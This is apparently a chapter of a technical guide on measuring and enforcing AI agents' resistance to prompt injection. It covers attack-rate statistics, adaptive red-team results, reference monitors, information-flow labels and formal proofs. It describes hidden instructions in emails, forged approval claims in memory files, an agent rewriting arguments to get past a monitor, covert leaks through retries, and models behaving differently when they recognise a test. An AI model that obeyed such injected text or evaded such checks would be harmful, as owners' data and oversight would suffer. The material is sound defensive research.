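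The testers must choose the number of trials in advance, because the bound doesn't hold if they keep testing until the figures look good. Fixing a flaw changes the platform, so trials run before the fix no longer count towards the claim.

An attacker can repeat attempts too. If each has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

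An attack success rate of 1 percent may be far too high for an assistant that reads every email a stranger sends. To keep the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts below 1 percent, the rate per attempt has to be below about 0.01 percent. Demonstrating that takes about 30,000 trials without a successful attack. A small team could run that many only if it automated both the attacks and the scoring.

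### Attempts that depend on one another

These calculations assume that attempts are independent. If a tester sends the same email 300 times, the results mostly apply to that one email. Varying the wording helps, but 300 rewordings of the same attack may still all fail for the same reason.

In Anthropic's coding test, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran an automated attacker against Claude Fable 5.1 in 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts in each. Without the extra safeguards against injection, 9.26 percent of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, the probability of all 200 failing in a given scenario would have been about four in a billion. Yet all 200 failed in nine of the 40 scenarios. Some scenarios are evidently much harder to attack than others, so the 8,000 attempts are weaker evidence about a new scenario than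 8,000 independent trials would be.

An adaptive attacker violates the assumption more seriously, because it uses each failure to improve the next attempt. Its chance of success can then rise during the test, so a low success rate over the first hundred attempts doesn't guarantee a low rate over the second hundred.

AgentDojo, a widely used fixed test set from 2024, gives an agent ordinary tasks with simple tools and places prewritten attack text in some of the tools' results. It is cheap to run and different teams can repeat the same test, so it is useful for detecting when an update has made a platform worse. But developers can design or train a defence around the known attacks, and the defence's score then measures only how well it handles those attacks.

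*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

One of those defences marks trusted text with special symbols, and another repeats the user's request after any outside text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 percent of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both. In a contest with more than 500 participants, human attackers found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

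Nasr and colleagues chose a suitable attack for each defence and allowed plenty of computing power. Their results therefore show that a determined attacker can beat these defences, but not how many resources that would take. The researchers also warn against using the figures to rank the defences, because the tests differed. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) had already explained why the company tests its own models with adaptive attacks.

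### Newer models and stronger attackers

By autumn 2026, the best models resisted most of the attacks that people had collected. To test whether the problem was nearly solved, Kurakin and colleagues built 100 new scenarios and an automated attacker of 16 cooperating agents, which could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. The attacker's goal was a specific but harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent record a set of health readings. A harmless goal better tests whether a model can ignore a stranger's instructions, since a model might refuse a harmful request merely because it recognises the harm.

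The researchers turned off Google's defences outside the model. The strongest attacker, which used Gemini 4 Argon, had these results.

| Model under attack | Scenarios that resisted 150 attempts | Scenarios that resisted the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |

Against Gemini 4 Argon, the attacker broke 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and 34 by the end. At a constant rate, it would have broken about 26. If the attempts had been independent, the pace should have slowed, because the attacker would have broken the easiest scenarios first. The numbers are small, but the acceleration suggests that the attacker was learning.

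Even a correctly calculated confidence bound applies only to attackers like those in the test, and a real attacker may be better. In the same experiment, Kurakin and colleagues used three weaker models as attackers, and none of them broke any of Gemini 4 Argon's 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. If the scenarios are independent, that result supports an upper bound of 3 percent, but the strongest attacker broke 13 percent.

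When the attacker is adaptive, it is sensible to count whole campaigns, in each of which the attacker starts afresh and uses the full budget. If testers run 30 separate campaigns and none succeeds, the upper bound on the attacker's success rate is about 10 percent per campaign. Testers should report this bound with the attacker's abilities and budget, and repeat the test when stronger attackers become available.

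Independent replication is difficult because most researchers withhold their attack software to prevent misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive attacker that anyone can download and rerun. It broke two of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outside defences switched on. A version of their own attacker broke six, with 25 attempts at each scenario. The difference could easily be chance. Both figures are low, which is some evidence that AgentDojo's scenarios, or the defences around the model, are much harder to beat than the undefended models in the main experiment, but the study didn't separate the two explanations.

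### Reading the figures in system cards

A verifier who can't afford a large test may want to rely on the model developer's figures. Anthropic gives these results for Fable 5.1, with thinking enabled. In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguards are probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions. The browser test adds a second check that can block dangerous tool calls.

| Test | Attempts allowed | Successes without injection safeguards | Successes with safeguards |
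|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Operating a computer's screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
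| Using a browser | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | No successes |

Against the stronger coding attacker, the safeguards cut successful attempts by more than three-quarters, but the attacker still got through in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The scenario count is more relevant to an owner who needs to prevent even one theft.

The choice of attacker matters even more. On the same 40 scenarios, with the same number of attempts, the stronger attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 with thinking enabled from 2.68 percent to 90.93 percent. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the scenarios used to score it. Real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment, and repeated attempts raise the risk of detection, so 90.93 percent may be too high as a forecast. But they can still practise in private, so 2.68 percent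 may be too low.

Much of the Fable 5.1 result comes from another model, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives requests that a separate filter suspects of involving a cyberattack. In the test with the earlier coding attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95 percent of the requests that received a valid response. In the later test it handled about 64 percent, including every request that led to a successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one.

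If those requests were independent trials, they would support an upper bound of about 0.1 percent for Fable 5.1. But the filter determined which requests reached Fable 5.1 and may have diverted the most dangerous ones, so the bound doesn't apply to all the attacks. The rate for the whole system is more relevant to users of the product.

No attack succeeded in the browser test, but that result needs similar caution. Counting all 1,100 attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.27 percent on the attack success rate. Counting only the 110 scenarios gives 2.7 percent, which is safer because attempts within one scenario are probably similar. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the new safeguards.

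Anthropic also reports a Gray Swan test that used 1,804 attacks from public contests across 37 scenarios. Fable 5.1 ran without injection-specific safeguards, but with its usual filters and the switch to other models. A single attempt succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1 percent chance of at least one success. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, at 9.2 percent with 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent.

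Anthropic leaves out models that the contestants had targeted, because attacks tailored to those models would make them look worse. Newer models may likewise look better partly because nobody has yet tailored an attack to them. Google's figures fit this explanation. According to Kurakin and colleagues, who cite Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, recent Gemini models score below 1 percent on attacks carried over from Gray Swan's contests. Their own attacker eventually succeeded in 34 percent of its scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon.

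A system card's summary can hide a decline shown in its tables. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for reporting weaker resistance to prompt injection under a reassuring headline. It also notes comparable safety regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. The later card for Fable 5.1 calls it Anthropic's most robust Fable-class model, which the figures support. But without the extra safeguards, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 did better than Fable 5.1 in both coding tests and in the browser test.

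Model figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a new version two months after the card for 5.1, and an owner who upgrades cannot assume that the old rates still apply. The newer model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audits found signs that this awareness shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of transcripts. The audits concerned general behaviour, not prompt injection, and cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the results. Testers can reduce the problem with realistic mailboxes and tasks, but cannot assume they have removed it.

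### Errors in scoring

When successful attacks are rare, even a small scoring error can badly distort the measured success rate. Suppose the true rate is 0.1 percent and the scorer wrongly reports a success in 1 percent of failed attempts. In 3,000 attempts, there would be about three real successes and 30 false ones, so the measured rate would be about 11 times the true rate. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a weakness in the scoring.

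Successful attacks that the scorer misses are more dangerous than false reports of success because they make the platform look safer than it is. If the scorer detects only half of the successes, 300 trials with no reported success support an upper bound of 2 percent, not 1 percent. Checking the reported successes by hand won't reveal this error, so the testers also need to examine a random sample of the apparent failures.

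Strict rules can cause such misses. Kurakin and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model's next output calls the right tool with almost exactly the intended arguments. This rule is clear and easy to automate, but if the model sends a stranger the right information in different words, or one step later, the scorer records a failed attack. The rule misses fewer successes in their experiment because the attacker keeps adjusting until the call matches. A tester who used the same rule to count thefts from a real mailbox could miss many of them.

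The scorer can also record a failed attack when no attack took place. The hostile email may have gone to the spam folder, or a tool may have timed out before the model read anything. Anthropic chose its browser scenarios so that the model always encounters the attack. On the example platform, the testers can check the recorded input to confirm that the hostile text reached the context window, and separately report the attempts in which it didn't. They should also test the scorer by sending the unique phrase to the outside mailbox through the same "send mail" tool and confirming that the scorer records a success.

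## Enforcing and proving rules outside the model

Attack testing can only estimate how often a model follows instructions from an untrusted source. To support a claim that an action never happens, the platform's owner needs code that blocks the tool call even when the model makes it.

### The reference monitor

Security engineers call such code a reference monitor if it meets three conditions. Every action has to pass through it, the programs it controls cannot tamper with it, and it is small enough to verify completely. The idea dates from research on military computers in the early 1970s. NanoClaw's permission check for creating agents failed the first two conditions, because it ran inside the container and a compromised agent could skip it.

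On the example platform, the monitor belongs at the entrance to the tool runner. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the software around the model the natural enforcement point because every action the model starts passes through it on the way to the host.

A verifier can test each condition separately. To test the first, the verifier sets the monitor to refuse everything and then uses the platform normally. If an email still leaves or a file still changes, some route bypasses the monitor. To test the second, the verifier uses each tool to try to change the monitor's code, rules and approval records. Zhang and colleagues tried a probe of this kind on their own defence, but it never tested the defence's real files because it looked in the default location and the files were stored elsewhere.

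For the third condition, the verifier lists everything the monitor relies on, which is usually more than the code that makes the decision. AGATE's list includes the adapters that connect it to each platform, the owner's declarations, the approval records and the host's mechanism for intercepting calls.

The verifier should also stop the monitor while the platform is running. The platform should then refuse every call, but some products let calls through when a check fails.

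### Effects the monitor cannot control

A monitor can check only the text of a "run command" call. Once the command starts, the new process can open files and contact servers without making another tool call. The container and its network restrictions have to control the process from then on, so they need the same three tests.

Remote services cause a similar problem. If the assistant creates a calendar event, the calendar company may email everyone invited, and the owner's monitor can't control those emails. In one OpenClaw run, Zhang and colleagues recorded an effect about 25 seconds after the tool had finished, with no matching event in the log.

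Some platforms don't let an outside monitor block anything. AGATE, which connects to three platforms, could block calls on DeepSeek Harness, but the connection that Zhang and colleagues tested on OpenCode could only record them. On OpenClaw, AGATE can block calls only if the developer connects the policy so that the platform waits for the policy's decision. A buyer who reads only that a security product "supports" a platform could end up with one that records calls there but can't block them.

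### Rules for single calls

The simplest monitor applies a rule to each call by itself. If *permit(c)* is the rule's decision about call *c*, the guarantee is:

for every call *c* that the platform carries out, *permit(c)* is true.

Enforcing a rule outside the model suits the claim that the assistant never mails an address outside the owner's approved list. The rule checks each recipient against the list and blocks mail to any other address, regardless of the model's reasoning. This assumes that all mail goes through "send mail" and that the rule and the tool interpret the arguments in the same way. In OpenClaw, the command filters and the shell interpreted them differently.

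AGATE adds approvals to such rules. An approval covers one session and the exact arguments the owner saw, so changing the recipient requires a new approval. By default, it expires after 30 minutes or three uses. Only an approval event from the host platform counts, so a claim in text that the owner has agreed has no effect.

In one test, a memory file falsely stated that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. When the operator had declared no tools in advance, AGATE refused the refund call as unauthorised. If the operator had declared the refund tool as generally allowed, the call would have passed the authorisation check, and only a separate check on the data could have stopped it.

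Across 12 business scenarios, the authorisation check denied five calls when the operator's list of declared tools had 22 entries, and 11 calls when the list was empty. A denied call is not necessarily a prevented attack. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many ordinary tasks the agent could finish with the empty list.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) offers a better way to measure how much the rules interfere with ordinary tasks. It tests the tasks once with every action that needs approval denied, and once with a simulated person giving approval. A real owner will miss some prompts and refuse others by mistake, so the second result is best treated as an upper limit on performance in real use.

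### Labels that travel with the data

Rules that check each call in isolation cannot distinguish the owner's request from a stranger's when both produce the same call. Information-flow control records where the data behind a call came from. It labels the data, carries the labels through every step and checks them before each action.

One label records integrity, which is either trusted or untrusted. Another records confidentiality as the set of people who may read the data. When the platform combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and its permitted readers are those the two have in common:

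*readers(x and y)* = *readers(x)* ∩ *readers(y)*.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give two basic rules:

1. The platform carries out a consequential call only if trusted data determined it.
2. The platform sends data only to people in its set of permitted readers.

Language models make these rules hard to apply. As with messages between sessions, the safe choice is to give the output the most restrictive label of anything the model has read. But once the assistant reads one email, every later call is labeled untrusted, and rule 1 stops it from sending mail for the rest of the session. Researchers call this build-up of unnecessary restrictions label creep.

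Two designs from 2025 reduce label creep by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tool calls. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, works as follows, according to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*:

1. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
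3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns only a value.
4. The interpreter records each value's sources and permitted readers, and applies a rule to them before every tool call.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop. When a tool returns data whose label is more restrictive than the context window's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the data, or use a quarantined model to extract something from it.

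### One invoice on the example platform

Suppose the owner writes, "Send my accountant the total on the plumber's latest invoice," and includes the accountant's address. The plumber's email contains the total, but someone who broke into the plumber's account has added a hidden request to send the owner's tax return to a third address.

| Step | What the planning model receives | Integrity of the data | Permitted readers |
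|---|---|---|---|
| The owner makes the request | The full text | Trusted | Anyone |
| "Read mail" returns the email | Only the name *mail1* | Untrusted | Owner, plumber |
| The quarantined model extracts the total as a number | Only the name *total1* | Untrusted | Owner, plumber |
| The planning model calls "send mail" with *total1* | | | |

The last call satisfies rule 1, because the owner's request determined both the tool and the recipient. But it breaks rule 2, because the accountant isn't among the readers of *total1*, so the platform blocks a reasonable request. To allow it, the owner has to add an exception, such as one letting the accountant read totals from invoices. The permitted readers then become the owner, the plumber and the accountant, and the platform sends the message.

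The hidden request fails whether or not the owner adds that exception, because it reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return a number. If the platform had put the email in the planning model's context window instead, rule 1 would still have blocked the theft, but it would also have blocked the owner's message.

The hidden text might still lead the quarantined model to return 9,400 instead of 940, and both rules would let the false total through. The owner could also require the message's contents to be trusted, but then the assistant could never forward a figure from an email without asking.

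### What the labels guarantee

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, meaning that secret data is never copied anywhere it isn't allowed. The proof doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's decisions. If the assistant emails the landlord only when the owner's bank balance is low, the email reveals something about the balance without containing it. Costa and colleagues argue that noninterference, the stricter property, would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could hardly make any outside calls afterwards.

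The proof also assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input, and the design assumes that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. The second assumption would fail on a platform with a malicious MCP server. Someone also has to label the data correctly.

CaMeL has no comparable proof. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two leaks in its tracking. The first occurs when the program skips a step. Suppose a plan sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never happens, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, although anyone who reads it learns that the balance is high.

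The second leak comes from ordinary Python code that runs outside the tracked part and retries when a plan fails. Whether a rule blocked the plan can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact. Fourteen such facts are enough to identify a four-digit PIN, because they can distinguish 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possibilities and there are only 10,000 PINs.

Garby and colleagues fixed both problems by designing a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every operation carries the labels and the retry loop runs inside the tracked part. They proved that every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is running, satisfies a form of noninterference that allows leaks through whether a program finishes. The proof checker Lean confirmed the proofs, which apply to the same interpreter that calls the model.

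### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. With the rules switched off, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the rules on, none succeeded against either, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark misjudged.

That clean result is partly due to how they labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real owner has to label fields without knowing where attacks will come from.

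The rules also stopped many ordinary tasks. This table gives the percentage completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES has a task completion rate 8 points higher than the ordinary agent with rules. An owner who currently has no rules would compare FIDES with the first column, where the loss is 34 points. Some of that loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables, which o1, a later OpenAI model, used better. But many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules exist to prevent.

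Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each with two newer models. Its rules reduced the completed runs from 66 of 96 to 36. Among the attack runs that finished, five of 622 succeeded without the rules and none of 588 with them. CaMeL's separation of its two models had therefore already stopped almost every attack, and the rules stopped the few that remained but cut completed runs by nearly half. That loss may be acceptable for bank transfers but not for shopping lists.

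Most of these attacks would have failed anyway, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never contain. The test also used AgentDojo's fixed attacks. This is less of a weakness here than in a test of a model's judgement, because the rules don't depend on how an attack is worded.

An agent written in LLMbda did better, completing 36 of 48 runs on GPT-5.2 with its rules on. It could do so because its plans are allowed to declare untrusted data trustworthy for a particular use (to "endorse" it). When Garby and colleagues removed that ability, two other models completed fewer tasks. All these figures are rough because there were only 16 different tasks.

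CaMeL's second, quarantined model also adds delay. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) reports delays of more than 10 seconds when that model has to process, for example, 10 emails. It suggests reusing plans for common requests and extracting data with ordinary code where possible, which together cut the delay by up to half in internal tests.

Other researchers are trying to reduce label creep. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call, so that the platform can drop the labels of the others. In its AgentDojo test, no attack call got past an integrity rule, but the method kept the labels of only "almost all" the attack flows, so an owner who uses it gives up some of the guarantee for convenience. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that giving sensitive tools to specific agents can reduce the loss from label creep without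 relying on such estimates. On the example platform, the agent that reads web pages would be separate from the one that sends mail.

### Rules over whole sequences

Labels follow data, but an owner may also want rules about which tools can work together, or in what order. The Dynamic Security Control Compositor applies such rules before the agent starts. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, give each tool a policy that states the most sensitive data it handles, whether it can send data out, which parts of the network it may use and how long a session may last. At the start of a session, the Compositor combines the policies of all the requested tools in four steps:

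1. It looks for direct contradictions, such as one tool that forbids sending data out and another that runs on the public internet.
2. For each security control, it takes the strictest setting that any tool requires.
3. It gives the whole session the highest sensitivity level of any tool, and keeps only the network zones that all the tools share. It rejects the session if confidential data and an outgoing tool would be together.
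4. It checks the combined data flow against any control set to "deny".

The third step shows why checking tools in pairs isn't enough. If one tool may use zones A and B, another B and C, and a third A and C, every pair shares a zone, but no zone is common to all three.

While the agent runs, the Compositor also tracks the sensitivity level of the data the agent opens. This level can rise but never fall, and the Compositor ends the session before confidential data can reach an outgoing tool.

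Because adding a tool is guaranteed never to loosen the combined rules, Schneider and colleagues conclude that a reviewer need only consider the new tool. That conclusion is too strong, because the rules can stay just as strict while the agent gains a dangerous ability that its policy describes wrongly. For example, their catalogue classifies the shell tool as internal-only. If the shell can reach the internet, a session could read files with another tool and send them out through the shell.

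Schneider and colleagues tried every combination of 16 policies. In the default mode, which requires every tool to have clearance for the session's most sensitive data, the Compositor blocked 79.2 percent of pairs and 95.5 percent of triples. In a looser mode without that requirement, it blocked 42.5 percent of pairs and 60.5 percent of triples. These figures measure how much the rules forbid in one catalogue. Schneider and colleagues did not test attacks or count completed tasks, and they demonstrated the runtime part on only three scenarios.

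The Compositor could severely limit what an assistant can do. In both modes, the catalogue's email tool cannot share a session with a tool that has a different policy, so an agent that sends mail could do almost nothing else. The owner of the example platform would have to split the invoice task between sessions and copy the total between them by hand. The Compositor also tracks whether data is secret but not whether it is trustworthy, so a stranger's email could still lead an agent to delete files.

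As the agent works, AGATE records fingerprints of what the agent reads, each covering 12 characters, and looks for the same text in later calls that cross a protected boundary. If a password from a file appears in a web request, AGATE can refuse the request even though reading files and making web requests are both allowed.

This works only while the text remains recognisable. In a test with a simulated mailbox, AGATE refused a call to delete mail permanently. The agent then rewrote the arguments, and the deletion call went through. Zhang and colleagues would like AGATE to reach the same verdict however an attacker divides a harmful action into steps, but they say they haven't shown that it does.

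Legitimate tasks can also involve copying text. Six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios contained a total of eight denials. Five came from legitimate reuse of a file's contents, two came from mistaken matches between file names, and only one followed the data rule as intended. A denial doesn't always prevent the agent from finishing, and Zhang and colleagues didn't report how many of the tasks failed.

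CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the order of a CaMeL plan before any tool runs. It translates the plan into a finite set of states and gives it to a model checker, a program that examines every possible path. A rule for the example platform might be:

on every path, if the plan calls "send mail", the owner has already confirmed the recipient.

If a path breaks the rule, the model checker returns that path, and the privileged model has to repair the plan.

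CaMeLoT can also reject a plan that leaves out a required step, such as closing a support ticket. A monitor that checks single calls cannot do this, because it can only block calls, not add a missing one. In a test with seven unsafe plans, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified CaMeL caught one, though Nikolaou and colleagues had deliberately chosen mostly rules that CaMeL cannot enforce.

Their other test used 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks. CaMeLoT completed 51 and CaMeL 49, and both blocked the same 17. In another 22, the plan didn't do what the user had asked, which better models might fix. CaMeLoT also needs a complete plan in advance, which an ordinary agent loop doesn't have because the model chooses each call after reading the last result.

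### Finding the rules through hazard analysis

All these designs enforce rules that somebody has already written. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find those rules. Engineers use STPA in aviation to find hazards in the interactions between working parts.

Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to a colleague. No attacker is involved, and each tool works correctly.

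The analysis begins with everyone the agent affects, here the user and the other people at the meeting. For each, the analyst lists what they value, turns each value into a possible loss, and asks what behaviour could cause it. The user's privacy and the colleagues' need for prompt notice lead to two precise rules:

- An email must not contain event details that are private from its recipient, unless the user confirms.
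- After every change to an event, the agent must send one email to each person attending.

The platform can block a flow, require it, allow it without asking, or ask the user. Doshi and colleagues want a component independent of the agent to enforce these decisions, using labels that each MCP server would have to supply. That works for a company's own tools, but a malicious server could supply false labels.

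The two rules are in tension. One cautious option they mention is to ban all email after the agent has listed the calendar's events, which would protect privacy. But the agent has to list events to find the conflict, so it could never send the notices that the second rule requires.

To check for such problems, Doshi and colleagues described the agent in Alloy, a logical language with a program that searches every case up to a chosen size. Without the rules, the search quickly found private data leaking into an email. Once they added the rules, it found no violations and confirmed that the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. This last check is needed because a set of rules that forbids everything would also have no violations.

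### OpenClaw's models

OpenClaw's maintainers have used a similar method on parts of their own design. Their *Formal verification (security models)* describes models written in TLA+, a language that represents a system as states and the steps between them. A program called TLC visits every state the model can reach within set limits and checks whether a claim holds in each.

The models cover authorisation, session isolation, tool controls, and unsafe configuration. For example, a command should run on a connected device only if it is on an allowlist and, if the owner requires it, someone approves it at the time. Each approval should work only once.

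One model covers a limit on how many unknown senders can be waiting for the owner's approval. Suppose one place is left and two requests arrive together. The platform handles each request in two steps, counting the waiting requests and then adding the new one. These four steps can happen in six possible orders. In two of them, the platform finishes one request before starting the other, and the limit holds. In the other four, it does both counts before adding either request, so it adds both and exceeds the limit. Repeated testing could miss those four orders, but a model checker tries all six. The fix is to make counting and adding a single step that nothing can interrupt.

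Many of the claims have a second, deliberately faulty model. In this case, the faulty model keeps the two steps separate, and TLC is supposed to report a violation. That violation shows that the check can fail, which guards against a claim written so badly that no model could violate it. OpenClaw's tests for Telegram lacked that protection and passed because of a flaw.

The maintainers acknowledge that the models don't verify the full TypeScript code, which can diverge from them. They also acknowledge that the results hold only for the states TLC explored and under stated assumptions, such as correct configuration. Outsiders currently can't repeat the checks because the repository that held the models is no longer publicly available.

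Several of the flaws that researchers reported in 2026 are close to the modelled properties.

| Modelled property | Reported flaw | How both can be true |
|---|---|---|
| A token keeps unauthenticated attackers out of the gateway | The platform sent its token to an attacker's machine | The attacker now has a valid token |
| A remote command has to be on the list and have any required approval | Anyone who could run commands could also change the approval rules | The attacker changes the rules first |
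| Under an isolating setting, each sender has a separate session | Adapters accepted a changeable name as proof of identity | A stranger can have a separate session and still give orders |
| The results assume correct configuration | A steered model could rewrite the gateway's settings | The assumption is false |

OpenClaw gives no date for the models, so some of these flaws may be older than the matching claims. The comparison is still useful because the flaws lie in the assumptions or in parts of the platform that the claims leave out, and none contradicts a claim as written. A verifier who reads such a model should therefore turn each assumption into a test of the running platform. The violations that the faulty models produce can also become tests for the same mistakes in the real code.

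OpenClaw claims that messages from different people don't end up in the same session unless the owner has linked or configured them. This claim needs careful reading because, according to a later passage, the default setting puts all direct messages in one session, which suits a single owner. If the owner of the example platform adds a flatmate and keeps a default like this, the flatmate's questions arrive in the same conversation as the owner's private ones.

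### Proving the code itself

A proof about the running code would remove the gap between model and implementation. For decades, this was too expensive for almost everyone. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 435 lines of code per person-year. At that rate, proving the code would take about:

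- 14 months of one person's work for a 500-line reference monitor
- 67 person-years for NanoClaw's 29,300 lines
- 1,000 person-years for OpenClaw's 434,453 lines

Writing proofs now takes far less expert labour. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced proofs that Claude had written for 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. The proofs reportedly total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026) and cover 239 entry points (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026), an average of about 750,000 lines for each.

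Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits language models because a small, verified proof checker rejects any invalid step. The model can make any number of mistakes before it finds a proof that passes, and nobody needs to read the proof, however long it is.

People do have to read the statement that Claude proved. It is that, for inputs below 64 megabytes, the test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on a mathematical description of a RISC-V processor and Linux. The seL4 proof established much more, that the kernel does what its specification requires, so the effort behind the two proofs isn't directly comparable.

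The absence of crashes is valuable in a library that opens attachments from strangers, but it would not have helped with most of the flaws in OpenClaw and NanoClaw, where the software kept running but did the wrong thing. For example, an adapter can accept anyone called "alice" without crashing.

The most useful proofs for an agent platform would cover the parts that decide what the model may do, such as the checks on recipients and file paths and the code that combines labels. LLMbda's interpreter shows that this is possible for a working agent. Its proof still relies on people to label the data sources correctly and put the right checks in the tools.

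### What a proof leaves to people

A checker can confirm that code follows a rule, but not that the rule protects the owner. If the analyst of the calendar agent had overlooked the user's privacy, the software could have enforced the remaining rule perfectly and still disclosed the medical appointment to a colleague.

Exceptions are a second weak point, but useful agents need them. FIDES lets a policy accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email, on the reasoning that one bit can hardly contain an attack. This is sensible for checking whether an email mentions a meeting, but dangerous for deciding whether to pay a bill, because the attacker needs only that one bit. A policy should also limit the number of such answers, since 20 of them can distinguish about a million possibilities.

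The agent written in LLMbda resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs, and both failures were caused by an exception to its rules. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a text file, the attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the plan had endorsed whatever the file contained as trusted. CaMeL's developers encountered the same case and placed it outside their threat model. Labels cannot distinguish a real bill from a forged one if the user has told the agent to trust the file. A verifier should list every exception, find out who can write the data it admits, and determine the worst that could happen if that data were false.

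Many designs send the hardest cases to a person. The earlier study in which only 13.6 percent of testers refused a dangerous command gives little reason for confidence. Even if two such people had to approve each command independently, they would stop only about a quarter of them:

1 − 0.864² ≈ 25 percent.

Doshi and colleagues point out that too many prompts lead to habit and fatigue. An owner who has approved seven harmless requests to copy text from a file is likely to approve the eighth even if it is harmful. The false alarms of the other designs are therefore a security problem as well as a nuisance.

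The platform should ask the owner for approval only when its rules cannot decide, and the prompt should show the recipient, the data and where each came from. AGATE binds the approval to those exact details, which prevents the agent from changing the recipient afterwards but cannot make the owner read them. A verifier can check whether the owner reads the prompts by occasionally inserting a harmless request that the owner ought to refuse and counting the refusals.

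When nobody is there to answer, AGATE refuses the call and keeps it for later review. For the plumber's invoice, this means a short delay for the owner.

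## Third-party components, updates and the decision to release

A verifier who has tested the example platform and proved its recipient check correct has evidence about one configuration, meaning one combination of model version, standing instructions, tools, skills, permissions, settings and code. When the owner changes any of these, some of the evidence stops applying. Repeating every check after every change would be impractical for most owners, so the verifier has to know which results depended on the part that changed.

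### What each change undoes

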